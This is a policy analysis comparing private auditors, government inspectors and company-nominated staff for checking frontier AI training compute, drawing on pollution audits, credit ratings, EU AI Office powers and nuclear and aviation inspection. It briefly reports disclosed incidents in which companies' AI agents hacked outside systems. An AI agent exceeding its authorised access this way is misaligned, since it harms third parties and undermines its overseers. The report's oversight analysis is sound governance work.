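Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of their experiment, whereas a compute regulator might have four, and each would soon get to know every company. Random assignment would still stop a company from picking the most lenient firm, but it could not stop auditors and companies from becoming familiar with each other.

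Bonuses are also less useful when there are few audits to judge. If the regulator back-checked 20% of its 50 visits a year, it would have ten results, or two or three for each firm, and paying bonuses on those would largely reward luck. Scoring firms on test cases like those in the licensing examination would be better, because each firm can face dozens of planted errors.

A regulator would also struggle to spot a suspicious pattern with so few declarations. The cluster of readings just below the limit was obvious because there were hundreds of factories. If three models were declared at slightly under 10^26 FLOP, that might be a coincidence, or their developers might have lawfully chosen smaller runs, so the regulator would have to investigate each one.

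Assignments should also last longer than a single visit. An engineer needs time to learn how a company labels its jobs and records failures. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when an auditor has to learn a client's books, and two years would probably be reasonable for compute audits.

Audits of training runs should be easier to double-check than audits of factory pollution. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, and plants in Gujarat knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run cleaner for the visit. The logs of a finished training run should stay the same if the company has to preserve them, so two teams can examine identical evidence and the regulator can ask them to explain any difference between their totals.

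### Credit rating agencies before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them, with AAA as the safest grade. According to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a bank that could not get an AAA rating from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. The strict agency lost the fee, and the security still went on sale with a high rating.

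Government certification did not prevent this. Scholl argues that the penalties for poor ratings came years later and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while an agency that refused the work would have lost market share immediately. A compute auditor could face the same choice if developers hired their own auditors. An error might be discovered only after a whistleblower spoke up or a second team repeated the work, and by then the auditor would have collected several years of fees.

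Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that found signs of bias in credit ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at a single agency and found that the team monitoring securities made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

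The reforms that followed left the basic arrangement in place. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement that required upfront payment for ratings, and Congress later restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. Upfront payment makes it harder for a company to withhold a fee after a disappointing result, but the company can still give next year's contract to someone else. That is the more serious problem for auditors with only a few possible clients.

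### The argument over a market for AI auditors

Supporters of licensed private verifiers point to the shortage of expertise in government. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. The government would license these regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve, and competition would encourage them to find better methods. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate.

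Hadfield and Freedman apply the idea to IVOs in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs. In their version, verifiers would design and run their own tests, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if it had lost its independence or its methods were out of date. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer that their AI agents had hacked outside systems, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argued that no independent institution would have discovered the incidents if the companies had kept quiet. This is a good argument for outside checks, but it does not show that developers should choose who carries them out.

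Scholl thinks the verification market would work much as credit ratings did, with verifiers doing the minimum the government required and competing on speed and price. Scholl also doubts that governments would impose severe penalties, such as taking away a verifier's licence. They have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few remain, and the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of only $745,000. Random assignment would stop companies from shopping for lenient verifiers, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods.

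This dilemma is serious for safety evaluations, because nobody has settled how to measure many of the risks and new methods are valuable. It is less serious for compute audits, because the regulator can specify most of the procedure and audit firms can compete for visits on accuracy instead of for clients. In Gujarat, the new scheme paid better, so more auditors wanted to join than it had room for, even though they could not choose their plants. A compute regulator could assign companies to audit firms at random but give more visits to the firms that did best on its test cases.

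Fathom's position is closer to Scholl's than the dispute suggests. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than mandatory verification, and criticises OpenAI's proposals for letting developers retain their own auditors. Compute declarations are mandatory, so this reasoning counts against letting developers choose who checks theirs. But the FRONTIER Act, which Fathom welcomed, would require each very large developer to retain an IVO, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). The bill-tracking service PRIA reports that Congress's audit office would monitor whether the market had enough capacity.

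At least one company that could be audited supports stronger separation. Anthropic (2026) suggested that agencies could rate safety evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly in high-stakes cases, with money from a common industry fund.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk may have to pay for it, which gives it a reason to want an honest assessment. This incentive suits safety assessments better than compute audits, because an insurer loses nothing if a developer understates the FLOP used to train a model that causes no harm.

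### Paying auditors from a public pool

The simplest way to keep auditors independent is for developers to pay the regulator, and for the regulator to choose and pay the auditors. At $2,000 a day, the hypothetical programme of 3,000 person-days would cost $6 million a year. A levy based on revenue would be safer than one on each declared chip, which would give companies another reason to leave chips off the inventory.

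Brundage and colleagues say that an audit firm should not depend heavily on one client, a rule that scarcity makes hard to follow. They note that other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm that worked only for five frontier developers, in equal shares, would get 20% of its fees from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that audit firms could also serve other kinds of clients. A pool also addresses the problem, because no developer pays the firm directly. The firm depends instead on the regulator, which might prefer auditors who find violations, so the fee should be the same whatever the conclusion.

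Brundage and colleagues urged progress by the end of 2026 on alternative ways of paying safety auditors, but had too little evidence to recommend a particular one. They mention regulator-run pools, industry levies, and payment by insurers or business customers. Evidence from Gujarat gives some support for a pool, as long as it is combined with random assignment and back-checks.

### Rules on shares, jobs and consulting

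Many people who understand frontier training own shares in the companies where they learned it. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the audited company and disclose any indirect conflicts. Under their proposal, anyone else on the audit may take part if they disclose their equity. They add that former employees of private companies may be unable to sell their shares at short notice.

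This compromise was written for broad safety audits, in which a specialist may contribute one small part. In a compute audit, the training engineer's estimate of utilisation can decide the case. A lead auditor without shares would add little protection if they could not follow the engineer's reasoning. Whoever estimates utilisation should therefore meet the same independence standard as the lead auditor, whatever their job title.

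Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. Where a long wait would exclude too many experts, Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks. A recent employee could safely explain the format of a log or show a colleague how the scheduler labels restarts, but should not estimate the total training compute. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could act as a front for such a subcontractor. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

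Restrictions on where auditors can work after they leave are harder to design. Suppose an engineer makes 12 visits a year, assigned at random among five companies. The engineer has only about a 7% chance of not visiting a particular company that year, so a two-year ban on joining inspected companies would soon cover nearly the whole industry. Few people would accept that without a large pay rise. A six-month ban after signing a finding, with pay, would cost less. The regulator could also require auditors to report job offers at once and take them off any case involving the company that made the offer.

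Rotation takes expert time because each new auditor has to learn the company's systems. When the US Congress reformed company auditing in 2002, three former heads of the securities regulator supported compulsory rotation, but the final law left it out. A compute regulator could rotate the engineer who signs the findings every two or three years while keeping a technician who knows the site. Limits on consulting take less expert time. A licensed firm can reasonably decline all work on frontier developers' compute records except auditing, and it can still work for hospitals, banks or smaller AI companies.

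### How exclusions shrink the pool

Strict rules can look harmless when considered one at a time. Suppose a country has 60 people who can judge whether a company's account of a training run is believable, and the regulator applies four exclusions in turn.

| Exclusion | People removed | People left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| Owns shares in a frontier developer | 15 | 45 |
| Left a frontier developer in the past two years | 9 | 36 |
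| Does paid consulting for one | 7 | 29 |
| Is seeking a job at one, or has a partner who works there | 5 | 24 |

If one in five of the original 60 people would take the job, the regulator could hire 12 engineers. With only 24 left after the exclusions, it could expect to hire about five. The hypothetical inspection programme needs between 4.2 and 5.7 engineers, depending on turnover and urgent visits, so the regulator would have no spare capacity and possibly too few engineers.

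Dropping one rule may help less than the table suggests, because several rules can apply to the same person. If nine of the 15 shareholders had also left a developer in the past two years, allowing shareholders to serve, or paying the cost of selling their shares, would bring back at most six people.

Applying the exclusions company by company would help far more. If each of the 36 excluded people had a tie to only one of five developers, and the ties were evenly spread, about seven people would be barred from auditing each developer, leaving 53 eligible. Some bias would remain, since someone with shares in a rival might benefit from a harsh finding, and someone looking for work may not want to offend any possible employer. The regulator could still accept many of these people if it knew about their ties and assigned them carefully.

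### When disclosure is enough

When an auditor's financial tie to a company is small, disclosing it is a reasonable substitute for excluding the auditor. An engineer with $500,000 of shares in the inspected company would lose $10,000 if a bad finding cut their value by 2%. An engineer with $100,000 in an index fund that holds 3% of its assets in the same company would lose $60 from the same fall. Excluding the second engineer would waste a scarce expert for almost no gain in independence.

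Disclosing a tie to the company can also be enough when someone else can easily check the auditor's work. A technician who owns shares in the company could count chips alongside a colleague who doesn't, because either could show the other a serial number. The same applies when a declaration is so far from the threshold that no plausible utilisation would change the result. In all these cases, the auditor should disclose the tie before the assignment begins, and the regulator should be able to choose someone else.

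Disclosing a financial interest is a poor safeguard when a judgement is close. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. An engineer may declare shares in the inspected company, try to be fair, and still find an estimate of 22% utilisation more convincing than one of 24%. A reader who knows about the shares cannot tell how far to adjust the estimate.

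If everyone available has a serious tie, the regulator could borrow an engineer from another country, or ask two engineers with ties to different companies to make separate estimates. If neither is possible and the case cannot wait, it could use an engineer with a tie, publish the reason, and treat the finding as provisional until someone without a tie has repeated the work.

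## Employ government inspectors

Government inspectors do not need the companies they inspect to renew their contracts, which removes one of the ties that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. They also have legal powers that private auditors have only if a statute grants them. But the regulator has to recruit on government pay, through government hiring procedures, and under ministers whose priorities may change. No government is known to check training compute on site, so the closest evidence comes from public bodies that test AI models, officials who check exported chips, and inspectors of nuclear and chemical sites.

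### What public employment offers

The EU recently wrote detailed powers of entry and inspection into AI law, and though they are not for compute, a compute inspector would need almost exactly the same ones. *Article 75a* of the AI Act, which the July 2026 amendments added, lets officials of the Commission's AI Office enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff, and seal rooms and files during an inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help and can call the police. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but may not demand the office's case file.

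Governments can also vet their inspectors. A 2025 advertisement from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reposted by IT Jobs Watch as *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, asks for security clearance, which requires at least two years' residence in the UK. A cleared inspector could read intelligence about a suspected undeclared data centre, while a government would hesitate to share that intelligence with an audit firm.

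Inspectors on a public salary earn the same whatever they find, even if the money comes from industry. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, but a power company cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. Under Article 75a, the EU's AI Office can reclaim its costs from a company that does not comply. The office therefore gains a little from an adverse finding, which it would not do under a flat levy.

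Public inspectors also answer to courts and legislatures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a company facing a possible fine at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, and normally lets its outside lawyers and technical experts see the Commission's evidence. If a fine rested on a compute estimate, those experts would closely check the inspector's utilisation figure.

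Legislators can also question a government body about its staffing, whereas nobody has a similar right to question a private audit firm. When a member of the European Parliament asked how many officials worked on advanced models, the Commission replied that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

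### Whether Article 92 reaches compute

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate general-purpose models for two purposes (European Commission, *Article 92*, official text as amended in July 2026). The office can assess whether a provider is complying with the Act when written information is insufficient, or it can investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. A disputed compute figure could fall under the first purpose, because a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP has a legal duty to notify the Commission.

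The Commission can demand access to the model through a software interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its implementing regulation adds the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it, and any level of access the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluation.

Neither text mentions entering a building, counting chips or reading a scheduler's records. The reference to hosting infrastructure comes closest, but hosting normally means running a finished model for users. The company may have trained the model on different chips in another country and used those chips for other work since. The Commission could argue that employee-level access includes the training team's logs. A provider could reply that the regulation grants access to a model but not to records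 of what a data centre has run.

Requests for documents are a better route to compute records. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as the first of three escalating powers, followed by evaluations and then orders to change or withdraw a model. According to Mondaq, Article 91 lets the Commission ask for documentation and any additional information needed to show compliance. The technical documentation the Act requires includes the computing resources used for training. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

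The new powers of entry apply to certain AI systems, such as a chatbot whose provider also built the underlying model, but not to general-purpose models as such. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists further exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and the courts. The powers also apply only within the EU, while American companies do most of their frontier training in the United States. Officials inspecting a chatbot might come across training records, and *Article 75a* lets them use what they collect for the purposes of the Act, but a compute finding obtained that way would invite a court challenge. For now, the Commission can check a compute figure on paper and perhaps by remote access, but it would need the company's agreement or a clearer law to inspect the chips in person.

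### The Commission's outside experts

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Providers may object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

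Uuk (2026), who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared an earlier draft with two other EU agencies' rules in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*. The medicines agency bars experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry within the past three years, and the food safety agency asks for five years of declared interests. Uuk did not want to copy these rules immediately because too few people were qualified. Under Uuk's proposal, experts could come straight from AI companies until August 2028, without restrictions based on past ties. After that, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would exclude them. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after an appointment before working for a provider.

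The final regulation requires the declaration of interests that Uuk found missing from the draft, but it omits the transition period and the ban on later jobs. Uuk's transition period would suit compute audits, where recent experience with large training runs is very useful, but the Commission should pay experts while they wait.

The scientific panel may be less useful for this work than its size suggests. It has 60 members, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, but under the panel's founding regulation, published on EUR-Lex, they should be independent of any AI provider. That probably excludes most people with recent experience of frontier training.

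### Staff, budgets and pay at three public bodies

The table compares the EU's AI Office with AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. AISI and CAISI mainly test models, while the AI Office enforces a law. None of them is publicly known to have a team that inspects compute.

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 145 in August 2026, with roughly 35 to 40 on the most capable models | About 250 in August 2025, about 90 of them technical | No reliable public count |
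| Budget | €46.5 million initially | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year |
| Technical pay | About $55,000 to $120,000 in 2025, lightly taxed | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 | Most federal salaries stop just below $200,000 |
| Access to models | Compulsory since August 2026 | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers |
| Express power to inspect training chips | None | None | None |

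The EU's headcount comes from Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Its pay and budget come from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, as does AISI's headcount. Mint's *AI oversight* gives the yearly budgets for AISI and its American counterpart, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports Britain's new funding.

The EU's safety unit has 36 people according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 37 according to tportal, and over 40 according to the Commission. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the office was adding 38 people in August, but that number is so close to the other counts that it may refer to the unit's existing staff.

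The 17 inspectors in the hypothetical 20-site programme would take up nearly half of a unit of 40, which is already busy. In August the AI Office sent requests about training content and copyright to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq. Dagens PS reports that supervising the most capable models will probably need more than 150 people, and Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030. Neither figure includes posts specifically for compute audits.

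Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to the Commission's answer to Parliament, so they could probably judge whether a seal or a cryptographic key was trustworthy. The answer does not show how many have run a large training job.

### Pay ceilings, slow hiring and turnover

The EU pays well by the standards of most jobs, but its rigid pay scales leave little room to compete for AI specialists. An engineer at the top of the AI Office's advertised range would earn less than a third of the lowest salary METR advertised for a cyberforensics specialist. The EU also recruits only its own citizens and tries to balance nationalities. Transformer reports that some applicants took other jobs while they waited for an answer.

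The office has struggled to meet its hiring plans. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and meant to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That November it planned to hire 53 more (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*). By August 2026 it had only about 145. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce an appointment until July 2026.

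Delays like these would badly weaken a small inspection team. Suppose a quarter of its five training engineers leave each year, as in the earlier staffing estimate, but recruiting, vetting and training a replacement takes 18 months instead of six. On average, 37.5% of the posts contribute nothing, and the team covers 37 or 38 visits a year instead of the 60 it could cover with a trained engineer in every post. Halving the delay would add about 11 visits a year without any new posts.

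AISI has hired much faster. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government for less than companies pay. AISI set out to avoid much of the usual civil service procedure, and it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. According to Transformer, at least two members of the EU's AI Office moved to AISI in 2025, so public bodies also take staff from one another.

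People may accept lower pay at AISI because they get to test unreleased models alongside well-known researchers. Inspection work, such as checking a company's failure logs against its electricity meter, is probably less appealing. A compute regulator could make the job more attractive by letting inspectors also research verification methods, but they would then have less time for visits.

### Dependence on companies and political pressure

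Public employees still depend on companies for access and explanations. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports from September 2026 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. That month, AISI wrote that Anthropic said nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, a minister said the institute was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A compute inspectorate that relied on goodwill could lose access to a site just as suddenly.

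Even with legal powers, inspectors would still depend on what the company's engineers tell them. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that designing rules such as compute thresholds requires "people who understand the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment". Enforcing those rules requires the same expertise. A government inspector without it could accept a false explanation even if they had no conflicts of interest.

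Governments can also become dependent on gifts from AI developers. A new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity will get up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The laboratory does not inspect either company, but a compute regulator that accepted free chips or credits from a developer would have a reason to keep that developer happy.

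Political pressure can affect which cases a regulator opens and how far it pursues them. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the US administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests, Dagens PS reports. Axel Voss, a German member of parliament, has criticized the Commission for enforcing the Act too weakly (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Dagens PS that headlines should not decide the office's priorities. Routine compute audits rarely make headlines, so managers could easily move audit staff to more urgent work.

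When the IAEA took on verification of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, it set up an office of more than 250 people. Most came from elsewhere in its inspection department, which did not permanently replace them. A legislature could protect compute inspectors with a separate budget and fixed rules for when they must visit, for example whenever a company's declared training compute falls within 30% of a threshold. A minister who wanted to spare a company a visit would then have to change the rule openly.

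### Export-control officers

Export-control officers at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) do the government work closest to an on-site compute audit. They live abroad and visit foreign buyers of American goods. BIS had about a dozen of these officers in 2024, and one covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

BIS carried out about 1,500 checks in 2023, some by agents who travelled from the United States for short periods. That total covers all controlled goods and doesn't separate out AI chips. If a dozen officers had done all the checks, each would have made about 125 visits, or one every two working days. That pace would leave no time to reconstruct a training run. A training engineer in the hypothetical compute programme makes 12 visits a year.

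These officers cannot enter a foreign data centre without the host government's cooperation. Since October 2022, BIS has threatened companies with trade restrictions when their government blocks a check for 60 days, and with harsher ones if the delay continues. The threat works when the buyer wants more American technology, but it would not help a regulator that sells no chips and has no other leverage over the company.

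One part of US export control already covers compute use. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* describes a 2024 rule under which foreign data centres can apply for approval to receive advanced chips more easily. Approved centres must report to BIS every six months on their chip inventory, their customers, and how they are using their computing power. BIS can also require them to accept on-site inspections and can bar them from supplying computing power above set thresholds to certain customers.

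An officer who compared such a report with scheduler and power records would complete much of a compute audit. But export-control officers come from law enforcement, and the rule does not require them to estimate a model's training compute. BIS could more easily bring an engineer with model-training experience on its visits than teach each officer to judge utilisation.

### Resident inspectors and international inspectorates

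Nuclear and chemical inspectorates have staffed technical visits for decades. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at power plants, while the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) mostly send teams from headquarters.

| | NRC resident inspectors | IAEA inspectors | OPCW inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Usually at least two per site, at more than 50 sites | 280 in 2021 | About 100 |
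| Typical recruits | Engineers, including some from the nuclear industry and the navy | Nuclear scientists and engineers from member states | Chemists, chemical engineers, and munitions and safety specialists |
| Training | Courses, supervised inspections and an oral examination, over one to two years | Several months of courses, then supervised inspections | Several months of courses and exercises |
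| Time limit | Seven years at one site | Normally seven years in the job, with exceptions | Seven years in the job |
| Objections | The plant cannot choose its inspector | A state can refuse a particular inspector | A state can refuse a particular inspector |

The time limits are all seven years but have different effects. An NRC inspector who reaches the limit moves to another plant or post, so the agency keeps the experience, whereas an OPCW inspector has to leave. A seven-year employment limit removes at least a seventh of the staff each year on average, even if nobody resigns, so a team of five engineers would lose someone about every 17 months. A compute regulator should limit how long an inspector covers one company, but not how long the inspector can work for the regulator.

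Resident inspectors learn how a site normally runs, which helps them recognise an odd explanation. They may also become friendly with the people they see every day. The NRC addresses this with the site limit, visits by other inspectors, and a ban on owning shares in the companies it regulates.

Copying the NRC directly, with two resident inspectors at each of 20 data centres, would take 40 inspectors, more than twice the 17 in the hypothetical programme. Many would spend their days confirming that no chips had been moved. The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips at first, but it would also ban training above 10^24 FLOP and is designed for parties that distrust one another.

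A domestic regulator could place resident inspectors at the developers' offices instead of their data centres. With five developers, it would need ten inspectors, since each developer would have a technician to follow the records and an engineer to talk to the people running the training jobs. The regulator might struggle to find five engineers for this work as well as for the visits, so one engineer could cover two companies if both agreed to the confidentiality arrangements.

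### The Uppsala comparison

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Uppsala University, June 2026), Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari asked what the designers of an AI treaty could learn from past arms control. They used a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 agreements made between 1959 and 2015.

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn an estimated $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI earn an estimated $500,000 to $3 million. Even the best-paid inspector would earn only about a quarter as much as the lowest-paid engineer. The gap would be smaller for the technicians who count chips. The Uppsala article argues that arms control has mostly recruited from fields with few private-sector alternatives, whereas AI inspectors would have many. It also attributes a loss of expertise at the OPCW to the organization's seven-year limit on staff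 tenure.

The article also found that inspectors working for international institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom states sent to check each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections to investigate anomalies and routinely check the most important sites.

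This finding describes what treaties provided for and doesn't show how well monitoring worked or how many staff it saved. Permanent institutions may use more remote monitoring simply because they have the budget and time to install it. The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved it about 277 person-days of inspection in 2010, roughly the field time of one and a half inspectors in the hypothetical compute programme. The savings might be larger for data centres, which already produce digital records, but someone would still have to investigate the alarms.

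Resident inspection has also worked between hostile states. According to the article, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They were looking for one type of missile. An inspector at a data centre's gate could catch someone removing chips but could not tell what those chips had trained.

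### Special pay scales

AISI gets round a low pay ceiling by adding a technical allowance to base salary. The job advertised on IT Jobs Watch has a base salary of £68,770 and an allowance of up to £76,230, for a maximum of £145,000, outside the normal pay framework for government technology jobs. Five training engineers at the maximum would cost £725,000 a year before pensions, about 1% of AISI's yearly budget. A regulator elsewhere could do the same, because it would need exceptional pay for only a few specialists.

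The United States has also let regulators in other fields pay more. In 2002 Congress let the Securities and Exchange Commission pay more than most federal agencies, bringing its salaries closer to those of the bank regulators. In 2024 it let the NRC hire some specialists directly and pay them more. A compute regulator would probably need to go further. Five engineers at the top of METR's range would cost $2.9 million a year, or 29% of CAISI's budget.

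Higher pay also brings back the conflicts of interest. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes AISI as staffed by former employees of OpenAI and Google. A regulator that recruits such people would need to hold them to the same rules on shares and assignments as private auditors.

### Secondments

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to the government for a fixed period. The regulator gets an experienced person quickly, without having to match their salary permanently. But secondees usually expect to go back, and their employer may still be paying them, so an engineer seconded from an AI company has a stronger conflict of interest than a former employee with no remaining ties to the company.

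If one of five frontier developers lends an engineer to the regulator, barring the engineer from inspecting their own employer would not be enough. The other four would have good reason to refuse to show their training code and failure logs to someone who would soon rejoin a competitor, so the engineer could end up with no frontier company to inspect. The engineer could still train other inspectors, design test cases with planted errors, or explain how large training jobs normally fail, none of which requires access to a rival's secrets.

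Universities and national supercomputing centres would be better places to borrow from. Their engineers schedule work on thousands of chips, deal with hardware failures and measure utilisation, though usually on training runs smaller than frontier ones. US law already lets universities, non-profits and state governments lend people to federal agencies for up to two years at a time, and the European Commission regularly borrows national officials. The regulator would still have to ask about research grants and free computing from AI companies, since both can tie people to the industry even if they have never worked in it.

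Short secondments are also less efficient. If an engineer comes for 12 months and spends three of them getting clearance and learning the job, the regulator gets nine months of work, or nine visits at a rate of 12 a year. The next secondee then has to start again. A two-year term would yield 21 visits for the same preparation.

### Shared international teams

Several countries could share the few training engineers they have. Suppose three regulators employ two each, and every engineer is busy on 70% of working days. If visits fall at random, both engineers in a given country are busy on 49% of days, but all six are busy on only about 12%. Sharing would be most useful for urgent cases.

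The EU already has a legal model for using government inspectors. *Article 75a* lets the AI Office appoint experts, investigators and auditors from national authorities, if those authorities agree, and ask a national authority to inspect a site on its behalf. The article also limits what the office may inspect, so the EU would need to extend these arrangements to general-purpose models before using them to audit training compute.

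Cooperation beyond the EU has so far focused on methods. Christoph describes an international network that is developing common approaches to testing models. Its members include the EU, the US, the UK, Japan and South Korea. The network could extend its work to compute accounting by agreeing on how to treat repeated operations or estimate utilisation. Inspectors from different countries would then at least calculate the same total from the same records.

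Sharing inspectors between countries would be harder than sharing methods. A borrowed inspector might learn secrets that would help a company in their home country, or might face pressure from a home government that wants its own developers to do well. The host country would want the right to refuse individual inspectors, as states can with the IAEA and OPCW. With only six engineers in the pool, a few refusals could leave nobody to send. Participating countries could agree on the list in advance, give everyone on it the same clearance, and allow later refusals only for a stated conflict of interest. The host regulator should sign the finding itself, so that a company that wants to challenge it can take the regulator to court.

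## Rely on people chosen by the inspected company

The engineers a regulator finds hardest to recruit already work for the companies it inspects. The regulator could let some of those employees act on its behalf, or it could accept the findings of outsiders the company invited in. The company chooses the people in both cases. An employee depends on it for salary and promotion, while an outsider has another employer but may need the company's permission to enter the building, question staff and publish.

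An employee or an outsider chosen by the company could start soon. An employee who ran the training job already knows how the scheduler labels restarts, why utilisation fell in the third week and which chips another team borrowed. A check that takes a visiting engineer 15 days might take that employee two or three, and the company would not have to show its code to anyone new. An outsider who already has a desk and a company laptop can skip weeks of negotiation over access. No regulator appears to use either kind of nominee to check training compute, so the best evidence comes from aviation for employees and from AI safety evaluations for outsiders.

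### How the FAA delegates to manufacturers' staff

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must find that a new aircraft design meets safety standards before airlines can fly it. It leaves much of that work to manufacturers that hold an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit of the company's own staff test, inspect and approve on the FAA's behalf. The process has six steps:

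1. The company applies. Under the rule in eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, it lists the functions it wants, explains where the unit would sit in the organisation and submits a draft procedures manual. It also names the proposed unit members, with their experience and the limits on what each may do, according to the reference article *Organisation Designation Authorisation (ODA)*.
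2. The FAA decides whether it needs the help. Its guidance calls delegation "a privilege, not a right", and the FAA considers its workload with the company, the benefit to itself and whether it has the resources to manage the arrangement.
3. The two sides settle the manual, which covers the knowledge each position requires, training, records, internal audits and communication with the FAA.
4. For each new aircraft, the FAA chooses which findings to make itself and which to delegate.
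5. Unit members make the delegated findings. An engineer might review a test plan, watch the test and approve the results, all on the company's payroll.
6. An FAA team reviews the unit's work. It can narrow the unit's authority to match its staffing and experience, as the law firm Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization* explains, and the FAA can suspend or end the arrangement.

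Before this system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers and dealt with them directly. Now it deals mostly with the unit and its managers. NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from an aviation trade association, reports that a recent FAA order will eventually replace more individual appointments with ODAs because the agency finds organisations more efficient to manage. Dealing with organisations saves supervisors' time but puts the company's managers between the regulator and the person who made the finding.

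### What the 737 MAX investigations found

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing employees had approved much of the aircraft's design on the FAA's behalf. The agency had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans at the start of the project and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

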